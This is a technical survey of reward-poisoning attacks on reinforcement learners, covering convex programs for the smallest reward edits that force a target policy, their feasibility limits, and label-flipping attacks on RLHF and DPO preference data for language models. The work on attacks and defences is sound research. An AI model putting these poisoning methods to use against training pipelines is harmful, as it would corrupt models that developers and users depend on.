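In 1964, Rudolf Kalman posed control theory's own inverse problem by asking which linear control rules are optimal for some quadratic loss. For continuous-time systems with a single control input, he answered it with a test of how the feedback loop responds to oscillations of every frequency. The target rules that Ma and colleagues call feasible are those that are optimal for some quadratic loss in discrete time with discounting. For the trolley, these are the rules with gains greater than $-1$ and at most 0.

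Kalman asked whether a suitable loss exists, while the attacker wants the one that requires the smallest change to the data. The later formulation from the 1990s, which uses linear matrix equations and inequalities, makes this search convex. Chan and colleagues describe a similar but general result from Iyengar and Kang (2005), that the inverse of a convex problem is also convex if the unknown parameters appear only in the objective and the objective's gradient is linear in them. If the constraints also contain unknown parameters, the inverse problem includes products of unknowns, which is why both attacks require fixed transitions or dynamics.

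### Paying an agent to change its policy

The closest forerunner of the attack had a benign purpose. Zhang and Parkes studied how a teacher, a website or an online shop could use incentives to make somebody follow a particular policy, a problem they called policy teaching. The interested party adds a payment $\Delta(s)$ to the agent's own reward in each state. It knows the agent's rewards and solves

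$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\Delta}\quad & V_\Delta(\text{start})\\
\text{subject to}\quad & (P^\dagger-P_a)(I-\gamma P^\dagger)^{-1}(R+\Delta)\ge\varepsilon && \text{for all non-target actions},\\
& V_\Delta(\text{start})\le D_{\max},\qquad \Delta(s)\ge0 && \text{for all }s.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $V_\Delta(\text{start})$ is the expected discounted total of the payments when the agent follows the target policy, and $D_{\max}$ is the budget. This is a linear program, and it already includes a margin to prevent ties.

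The payments recur for as long as the agent acts, whereas a poisoner edits each record once. Suppose the party wants the taxi to move every hour with a Q-value margin of 1 and may attach payments to actions. The constraint at the station is $0.1V_1-x_1\ge1$, and $x_1$ cannot fall below 1 because the party may not punish the driver, so the value of always moving must be at least 20. Moving originally earns nothing, so the payments must provide all of that value, and the budget must be at least 20. Even with a tiny margin, the payments must be worth more than 10, which is what the driver gives up by not staying. If the party could impose fines, it could threaten to charge 2 for every hour of staying, and the scheme would cost nothing because a driver who always moves would never pay the fine.

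The linear program requires knowing the target policy in advance. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), the party instead has its own reward for each state and wants the policy that earns it the most among those it can induce within its budget. Zhang and Parkes proved that this problem is NP-hard by using the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit. Their agent decides, item by item, whether to carry each one and dislikes the weight, while the party values the items and must compensate the agent from a limited budget. Finding the best policy within that budget then solves the knapsack problem. Their mixed-integer program has a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair and also limits the payment in each state. The method scaled to problems with 20 states and 5 actions.

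Usually the party doesn't know the agent's rewards either. It can guess them, offer the incentives that would work if the guess were right, and watch what the agent does. If the agent deviates from the target policy, its new behaviour gives more Ng-Russell inequalities, which rule out the guess. The margin ensures that incentives based on a nearly correct guess still work. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009) gave conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically. They also tested the method on a simulated advertising network and extended it to partly specified targets.

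### Reward shaping changes the rewards but not the policy

Programmers also edit rewards to make learning faster. In potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, they choose a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. This lowers the Q-value of every action in $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so neither the gaps nor the optimal policy changes.

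Ma and colleagues compared shaping with their attack on the two-state data set. They set each state's potential to its optimal value, which is 10 for both states, so shaping adds $0.9\cdot10-10=-1$ to every reward.

| Data set | Reward for staying | Reward for moving | Q-value of staying | Q-value of moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Shaped | 0 | $-1$ | 0 | $-1$ |
| Poisoned | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

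Both edits change all four rewards by 1 and have a 2-norm of 2, but only the attack changes the policy. Shaping speeds up value iteration. Starting from zero, value iteration needs 66 passes to bring the original Q-value of the stay action to within 0.01 of 10, while the shaped Q-values are exact after one pass. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that this choice of potential turns the reward into the optimal advantage, which is the Q-value of an action minus that of the best action. Optimal actions then earn 0, and every other action is immediately penalized by the amount its Q-value falls below the best action's.

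### How the norm chooses among equivalent rewards

Shaping a poisoned reward table also preserves its optimal policy and the gaps between action values, so each successful attack belongs to a family of reward tables that share both. A learner that shapes its rewards after an attack still adopts $\pi^\dagger$.

The family contains nothing but shaped versions of one table. Suppose that $R$ and $R'$ have the same gaps, and let $\Phi(s)$ be the value of $\pi^\dagger$ in state $s$ under $R$ minus its value under $R'$. Each Q-value is the state's value minus a gap, so the Q-values also differ by $\Phi(s)$. Solving the Bellman equation for the rewards then gives

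$$R'(s,a)-R(s,a)=\gamma\,\hat P(s,a)\cdot\Phi-\Phi(s),$$

which is the average effect of shaping with potential $\Phi$. There is one free number per state, so the taxi's family has two dimensions.

Someone who sees only the learner's optimal actions knows even less about its rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that optimal behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that preserve the set of optimal actions, and these changes can also alter the gaps.

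The norm selects a member of the family. The four edits of the taxi data that tied for the smallest 1-norm all produce gaps of exactly 1, so they are shaped versions of one another. One of them, the even edit, changes every reward by 1. Shaping it with potentials of $-10$ at the station and $-8$ at the airport gives another, which raises the reward for leaving the station by 3.8 and lowers the reward for staying at the airport by 0.2.

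Under the 2-norm, only one member is optimal, and its edit is perpendicular to every possible shaping change. Otherwise the attacker could add a little shaping and make the edit shorter without affecting any gap. Applying this to a potential that is nonzero only in state $s$ gives a simple rule for the optimal changes:

$$\sum_{t:\,s_t=s}(r_t-r_t^0)=\gamma\sum_{t:\,s'_t=s}(r_t-r_t^0).$$

The changes to records that start in a state add up to $\gamma$ times the changes to records that end there. This is why, in the maze with the penalised cells, the changes are multiplied by 0.9 with each step along a route. The rule also gives the change of 2.14 at the terminal cell, where the record for going up both starts and ends. The reward for entering that cell changes by 0.24, and $0.9\times(0.24+2.14)\approx2.14$.

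## When does the program have no solution, or a solution that fails?

The attack on a tabular planner always has a solution if the attacker can write any number into any record, the data cover every state-action pair, and the learner fits a separate reward to each pair. Even then, the edit works as planned only if the attacker has predicted the learner's model correctly.

### Limits on the rewards

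Suppose the learner rejects every reward outside a range from $l$ to $u$. As in the earlier attack on groups of learners, the attacker gets the largest possible margin, $u-l$, by recording $u$ for all target pairs and $l$ for all others. To see why no edit can do better when actions have later consequences, take the state $s$ where the target policy has its lowest value, $V_{\min}$. A detour from $s$ earns at least $l$ and leads to states worth at least $V_{\min}$, so

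$$g(s,a)\ \le\ V_{\min}-l-\gamma V_{\min}\ =\ (1-\gamma)V_{\min}-l\ \le\ u-l.$$

The last step holds because no policy is worth more than $u/(1-\gamma)$.

If the taxi's rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible margin is 1, which swapping the 0s and 1s achieves. The program has no solution for a larger margin, but it has one for every target policy if the margin is small enough. A range check on the rewards so limits the margin, but an attacker can still impose any target policy.

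Range limits are more effective when combined with other restrictions. Suppose the attacker must also leave the target rewards unchanged. Moving then earns 0 forever and staying earns at least 0, so moving can never be strictly better. Either restriction alone would leave the attack possible, because the attacker could record 1 for moving and 0 for staying under the range limit, or $-1$ for staying under the fixed target rewards.

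### Pairs without records

If the taxi's data contain no record of staying at the station, the attacker has no reward to edit for that state-action pair, and the result depends on how the learner treats missing pairs. A learner that considers only recorded actions will never choose to stay there, which removes one of the attacker's constraints. But if the target policy requires the missing action, such a learner can never adopt that policy.

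Another learner might assume a default reward and a default next state. These defaults are constants in the attacker's program, so the program remains convex, but the attacker can change fewer rewards. If the learner correctly guesses that staying at the station earns 1 and leaves the taxi there, the 2-norm of the smallest edit that achieves a margin of 1 rises from 2 to 2.82.

An optimistic learner might assume that an untried action earns the highest permitted reward, $u$, forever, which is worth $u/(1-\gamma)$. If the attacker's rewards can't exceed $u$ either, no target policy can be worth more than that, so the attack is impossible when even one non-target state-action pair is missing from the data.

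### Mistakes about the learner's model

An attacker may also predict the wrong discount factor. In the layout that fits the published results for the maze with penalised cells, the 1-norm attack adds 3.27 to one reward in the terminal cell. With $\gamma=0.9$, this makes the short route better than the long one by the required 0.1 at the fork. With $\gamma=0.89$, the short route is about 0.96 worse and the attack fails, because the learner gives less weight to the rewards it would collect after arriving. With $\gamma=0.91$, the short route is better by about 1.24. The taxi attack that swaps all four rewards works for any discount factor, because both stands remain equally valuable and the gap is the difference between the two rewards.

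Errors in the predicted transitions also matter more when states differ in value. Let $\tau$ be the largest total absolute difference, for any state-action pair, between the next-state probabilities that the attacker expects and those that the learner fits. Let $\operatorname{sp}(V^\dagger)$ be the difference between the highest and lowest state values in the poisoned model. Such an error changes the expected value of the next state by at most $\frac{\tau}{2}\operatorname{sp}(V^\dagger)$. By the same argument as for reward errors, the target policy remains the only optimal one if

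$$\tau<\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{\gamma\,\operatorname{sp}(V^\dagger)}.$$

After the swap, both stands are worth 10, so no error in the transitions can undo the attack. The edit that raises only the reward for leaving the station, to 4.22, makes the station worth 22.2 and the airport 20. With a margin of 1, this edit is certain to work only if $\tau$ is below 0.05.

### Learners with shared features

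When there are too many states for a table, a learner can describe each state-action pair by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and fit the reward as a weighted sum $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$. Changing one pair's reward then also changes the fitted rewards of others.

Some targets can be impossible to reach when the learner fits a linear model. Suppose a driver can charge 10, 15 or 20 for a trip, and the learner fits a straight line to the reward as a function of the price. The middle price can never be strictly best, because its fitted reward is always the average of the other two. If the attacker records a reward of 3 for the middle price and 0 for the others, with one record each, the learner fits a flat line at 1. If the learner instead kept a separate estimate for each price in a table, the same edit would make the middle price best by a margin of 3.

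Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for whether an attacker can force a policy on a learner with linear features. Their learner keeps collecting data for $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, and both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. The attacker sees every reward before the learner does and can change it. It succeeds if the learner follows the target policy in nearly all episodes while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than $T$. With $\theta_h$ for the true reward weights at step $h$ and $\theta_h^\dagger$ for the poisoned ones, the test is

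$$
\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon^*=\max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\quad&\varepsilon\\
\text{subject to}\quad&Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)+\varepsilon&&\text{for }a\ne\pi^\dagger(s),\\
&\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h,\\
&\lVert\theta_h^\dagger\rVert_2\le\sqrt d&&\text{for every step }h.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint requires the margin, and the second leaves the rewards of target actions unchanged. Both are linear and apply at every step, in the states that the target policy reaches at that step. The third is a convex quadratic constraint that limits the size of the poisoned rewards.

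If $\varepsilon^*>0$, the attack works because the attacker changes rewards only when the learner deviates from the target policy. The learner loses at least $\varepsilon^*$ in reward each time it deviates, so it deviates at most (regret)$/\varepsilon^*$ times, where regret is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy. For a good learner, regret grows more slowly than $T$, and so does the total change to the rewards.

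If $\varepsilon^*<0$, no attack with small total changes to the rewards can make LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear features, follow the target policy almost all the time. A learner that did so would collect so much data on the target actions that small total changes would have almost no effect on its estimates for them. If those estimates still ranked the target actions highest, they would give a solution of the program with $\varepsilon\ge0$, which contradicts $\varepsilon^*<0$.

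A batch attacker can drop the second constraint because it changes each record only once. Suppose a driver chooses between a half-day shift and a full-day shift, described by a single feature with values 0.5 and 1. The true weight is 1, so the rewards are also 0.5 and 1, and the attacker wants the driver to work half days. Leaving the half-day reward unchanged keeps the weight at 1, so $\varepsilon^*=-0.5$ and the program classifies the target as safe. But if the attacker can reverse the sign of every recorded reward, the learner fits a weight of $-1$. It then predicts rewards of $-0.5$ for the half day and $-1$ for the full day, so it chooses the half day.

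The features limit what the attacker can achieve against both kinds of learner. The attacker cannot make the learner choose the middle price, however much the attacker changes. If some weights give the target a positive margin, multiplying them by a large enough number gives any margin the attacker wants. For a fixed data set, the attacker can replace the second and third constraints with the learner's regression equations, which are linear in the rewards and the weights, and minimise the norm of the edit. The problem remains convex as long as the transitions stay fixed.

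The program's one gap is that its Q-values assume the learner follows the target policy even in states where the program requires no margin. The attacker can close this gap with the upper limits on off-route values described earlier.

### Does the test predict which attacks work?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. The attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. None of these tasks is exactly linear, so they trained neural networks to find features in which each task is approximately linear. Because the training involves chance, it produced different feature sets for the same task, and the program classified some as attackable and others as robust. They collected 100 of each kind and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes.

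| Task | Rated attackable: cost levelled off | Rated attackable: learner reached the attacker's goal | Rated robust: cost did not level off | Rated robust: learner did not reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (robot) | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

An "attackable" rating was almost always right. A "robust" rating was less reliable, since the learner still reached the attacker's goal in 7 to 12 per cent of those cases. Each rating applies to a set of features, not to the task, so a designer who retrained the network on the same task could turn a robust learner into an attackable one without noticing.

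### Accepting any of several policies

An attacker might accept any of several policies, for example because it only wants to keep the learner away from one action. This gives it more ways to succeed, but the feasible set may no longer be convex. Suppose a driver at a depot can take the coast road, take the hill road or stay put, and the attacker accepts either road as long as it beats staying by at least 1. If staying earns 0 and the choice has no later consequences, rewards of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for the two roads both succeed. Their midpoint, $(0.5,0.5)$, fails because neither road beats staying by 1.

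For a single decision, the attacker can solve one convex program for each acceptable action and keep the solution that changes the rewards least. With two acceptable actions in each of twenty states, this would take more than a million programs, one for each combination. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, where a designer changes rewards to keep an agent from taking forbidden actions and measures the change in the 2-norm. The designer can easily find a solution by picking any permitted policy and forcing it. But they proved that finding the smallest change is NP-hard in general, even to within a factor that grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{|S||A|}$.

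The difficulty disappears if actions don't affect the next state, because the designer can then treat each state separately. The policy that requires the smallest edit takes the permitted action with the highest original reward in each state. Suppose four actions earn 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, only the last two are permitted, and the chosen action's reward must exceed the others by at least 1. The smallest edit raises the reward of 1 to 2.67, lowers the rewards of 3 and 2 to 1.67, and leaves the last one unchanged. When actions do affect the next state, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search, which may miss the smallest edit.

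*On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, by Buchheim and Duer (2026), finds a similar divide in inverse optimisation. They ask whether someone can adjust the parameters of a linear program so that its solution falls in a target set. For a program in standard form, with equations and non-negative unknowns, this is tractable if the target specifies every unknown, but NP-complete if the target leaves some open, even when it fixes only one. The planner's problem over occupancies is in standard form, and a complete target policy fixes all the occupancies. But the hardness result doesn't transfer directly to reward poisoning, because Buchheim and Duer also allow changes to the constraints and links between parameters.

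Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend their test to sets of policies by letting the program choose the policy as well as the rewards. Because the choice of policy is discrete, the result is no longer a single convex program. The extension also requires all the candidate policies to reach the same states. If they don't, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recommend solving the original program for each candidate.

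### Editing transitions or states

When the attacker edits transitions, products of unknowns can appear in two places. Rakhsha and colleagues use the same occupancy equations as the planner's linear program, and these contain terms of the form $\mu(s)\,P(s'\mid s,\pi^\dagger(s))$. Both factors are unknown because $\mu$ depends on $P$. The policy's score, $\sum_s\mu(s)R(s,\pi^\dagger(s))$, multiplies occupancies by rewards, which are also unknown if the attacker edits rewards as well.

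An attacker who can edit only transitions may also have no solution. If the taxi's rewards remain 1 for staying and 0 for moving, a taxi that always moves earns nothing, wherever each move takes it. Staying for an hour earns 1, so no change to the transitions can make "always move" optimal.

Editing the recorded states of a linear-quadratic learner causes similar problems. The learner estimates its dynamics by regressing each state on the previous state and control, so edited states appear on both sides of the regression. King and colleagues avoid this part of the problem by first choosing the dynamics $\tilde A$ that the learner should infer and then simulating states that follow them. Their system runs in continuous time, where the conditions for a target gain $K^\dagger$ are

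$$\tilde A^\top X+X(\tilde A+BK^\dagger)+Q=0,\qquad RK^\dagger=-B^\top X.$$

The attacker knows $Q$, $R$ and $B$, but the first equation multiplies the unknown dynamics $\tilde A$ by the unknown value matrix $X$. With one state and one control, the second equation determines $X$, so no product of unknowns remains. In the example with four states and two controls, the second equation leaves three of the ten independent entries of $X$ free, so products of unknowns remain.

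King and colleagues alternate between solving for $\tilde A$ with $X$ fixed and solving for $X$ with $\tilde A$ fixed. Each step is a convex problem. In the example, the learner's gain came close to the target, and the largest error was in an entry that came out as 9.22 instead of 9.36. However, the method doesn't guarantee the smallest change, and it minimises the change to the dynamics instead of the change to the recorded states. It also assumes that the learner already knows its loss, because otherwise the recorded losses would no longer match the edited states.

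### Pessimistic and regularised learners

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each action's fitted reward, with larger penalties for actions with fewer records. If the penalty depends only on the number of records, say $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, an attacker who edits rewards cannot change it. Only the Bellman equation in the program changes, by a constant, so the problem stays convex, but the attacker may have to change the rewards more. For the driver with 100 records of staying and one of moving at each stand, the penalties are 0.1 and 1. The smallest attack that achieves a margin of 1 then has a 1-norm of 5.8 instead of 4.

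The program is no longer convex if the penalty grows with the spread of the recorded rewards. An attacker could then make staying less attractive by adding a large amount to half of the rewards recorded for staying and subtracting the same amount from the other half. Swapping the two halves would work just as well, but averaging the two edits leaves the rewards unchanged, so the attack fails.

A regularised learner pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$. It chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on their Q-values. With a penalty of $\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$, its best policy satisfies

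$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}.$$

If the attacker wants one particular set of probabilities, the logarithm is a constant, so the margin inequality becomes a linear equation and the program stays convex. But no finite rewards can make the learner choose an action with certainty. Suppose the reference policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability at each stand, $\beta=1$, and the attacker wants the taxi to move 99 per cent of the time. The gap must then be $\log 99\approx4.6$, and the smallest edit has a 2-norm of 5.6, compared with just over 1 for a planner without the penalty.

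The problem changes again if the attacker accepts any policy close to the target. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) compares learners with and without regularisation. For a learner without it, the successful reward weights form a region with flat sides, described by the same comparisons with neighbour policies as before. Regularisation makes the region's boundary curved.

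### Learners trained on preferences

Nika and colleagues study attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training language models. People compare two answers and mark the better one. The learner fits a reward to these labels, since the data contain no numerical rewards, and then trains a policy on it. The attacker adds as few invented comparisons to the data as possible, so the objective is a whole number instead of a norm.

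The step that fits the rewards also changes, from least squares to logistic regression. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and let $\eta_i$ be the share of labels that favour the first answer. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the fitted reward weights $\omega$ satisfy

$$\sum_i\eta_i z_i=\sum_i\sigma(\omega\cdot z_i)\,z_i.$$

This equation is linear in the labels but not in the weights. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito et al., 2025) therefore has the attacker choose the weights in advance. The right-hand side is then a constant, and finding the smallest change to the labels is a convex program in which each $\eta_i$ must lie between 0 and 1. Fixing the weights means giving up the search over all the weights that would produce the same behaviour, which the tabular program carries out automatically.

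The method can also improve an existing attack by taking any set of flipped labels that works and searching for a smaller change with the same sum on the left-hand side. Kusaka and colleagues found that this shrinks the attack most when there are many more comparisons than features, because many different sets of labels then give the same fit.

In practice, labels are usually binary, but the program allows fractions. Under the 1-norm, the problem is a linear program with one equation per feature, so if every original label is 0 or 1, some optimal solution has at most as many fractional labels as there are features. The attacker still has to round those.

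Insisting on whole flips makes the problem much harder. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward. For policies with linear features, flipping label $i$ shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector $v_i$, whatever the current policy is. At the learner's final policy the gradient must be zero. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the original loss at the target policy, the attacker needs

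$$\sum_i x_iv_i=-g^\dagger,\qquad x_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

The equation is linear, but the set of possible flips is not convex. Deciding whether any set of flips comes within a given distance of the target is NP-hard. Each flip contributes a vector of length at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a parameter of the training loss, so an exact attack needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2/(2\beta)$ flips.

Yang and colleagues offer two approximate methods, one of which adds flips one at a time. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses that method to test defences. The attack's target is the policy as far from the reference as the clean policy, but in the opposite direction. The attack moved the learner substantially away from the clean result.

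### Small experiments and well-informed attackers

A NeurIPS reviewer of Ma and colleagues' paper called the experiments "underwhelming" and asked whether the problems were small because the attack didn't scale. Later run times show that the attack can handle a hundred states. The control tasks above have continuous states, but the attacker there works with a small set of learned features, so these tasks provide little evidence of how fast a solver would handle a very large table.

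The outside reviewer's objection to Ma and colleagues' paper was that it covered only fixed data sets and simple algorithms, "far from real applications". Rakhsha and colleagues extended the attack to learners that keep collecting data by giving them feedback from a poisoned model instead of the real environment. If the target policy has a score margin of $\varepsilon$ in that model, the expected share of steps on which a learner without discounting deviates from it is at most

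$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon T}\Big(\mathbb E[\text{regret}]+2\lVert V^{\pi^\dagger}\rVert_\infty\Big),$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest occupancy that any neighbour policy has in the state where it deviates. The better the learner is at its task, the faster it adopts the attacker's policy.

These attacks still assume that the attacker knows the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues drop this assumption with a two-stage attack. The attacker first uses estimated transitions to steer the learner towards the target policy, then uses the data from that stage to work out how heavily to penalise other actions. The total cost grows in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee assumes, among other things, that the learner's regret stays within a certain bound despite the attack.

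The proof also relies on the false claim that limiting poisoned rewards to the range from 0 to 1, as the attack does, can only lower the reward of a penalised action. The limit raises every negative reward to 0. In the taxi example, the attacker would have to penalise staying by more than 1, which makes its reward negative. The limit raises that reward to 0, the same as the reward for moving, so the required margin disappears. The argument works if every penalised reward is at least 0 before the attack applies the limit.

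An attacker who edits a fixed data set cannot learn by watching the learner in this way. They have one attempt, so they need either an accurate copy of the data or a margin large enough that the attack still works despite their errors.

The most realistic attacker is the one Kusaka and colleagues describe, a paid annotator who can choose labels but cannot change the texts. Even this attacker may have less freedom than the program assumes, because other annotators may be the ones labeling the comparisons most useful to flip. Holding those labels fixed adds only linear constraints, so the program stays convex, but it may no longer have a solution.
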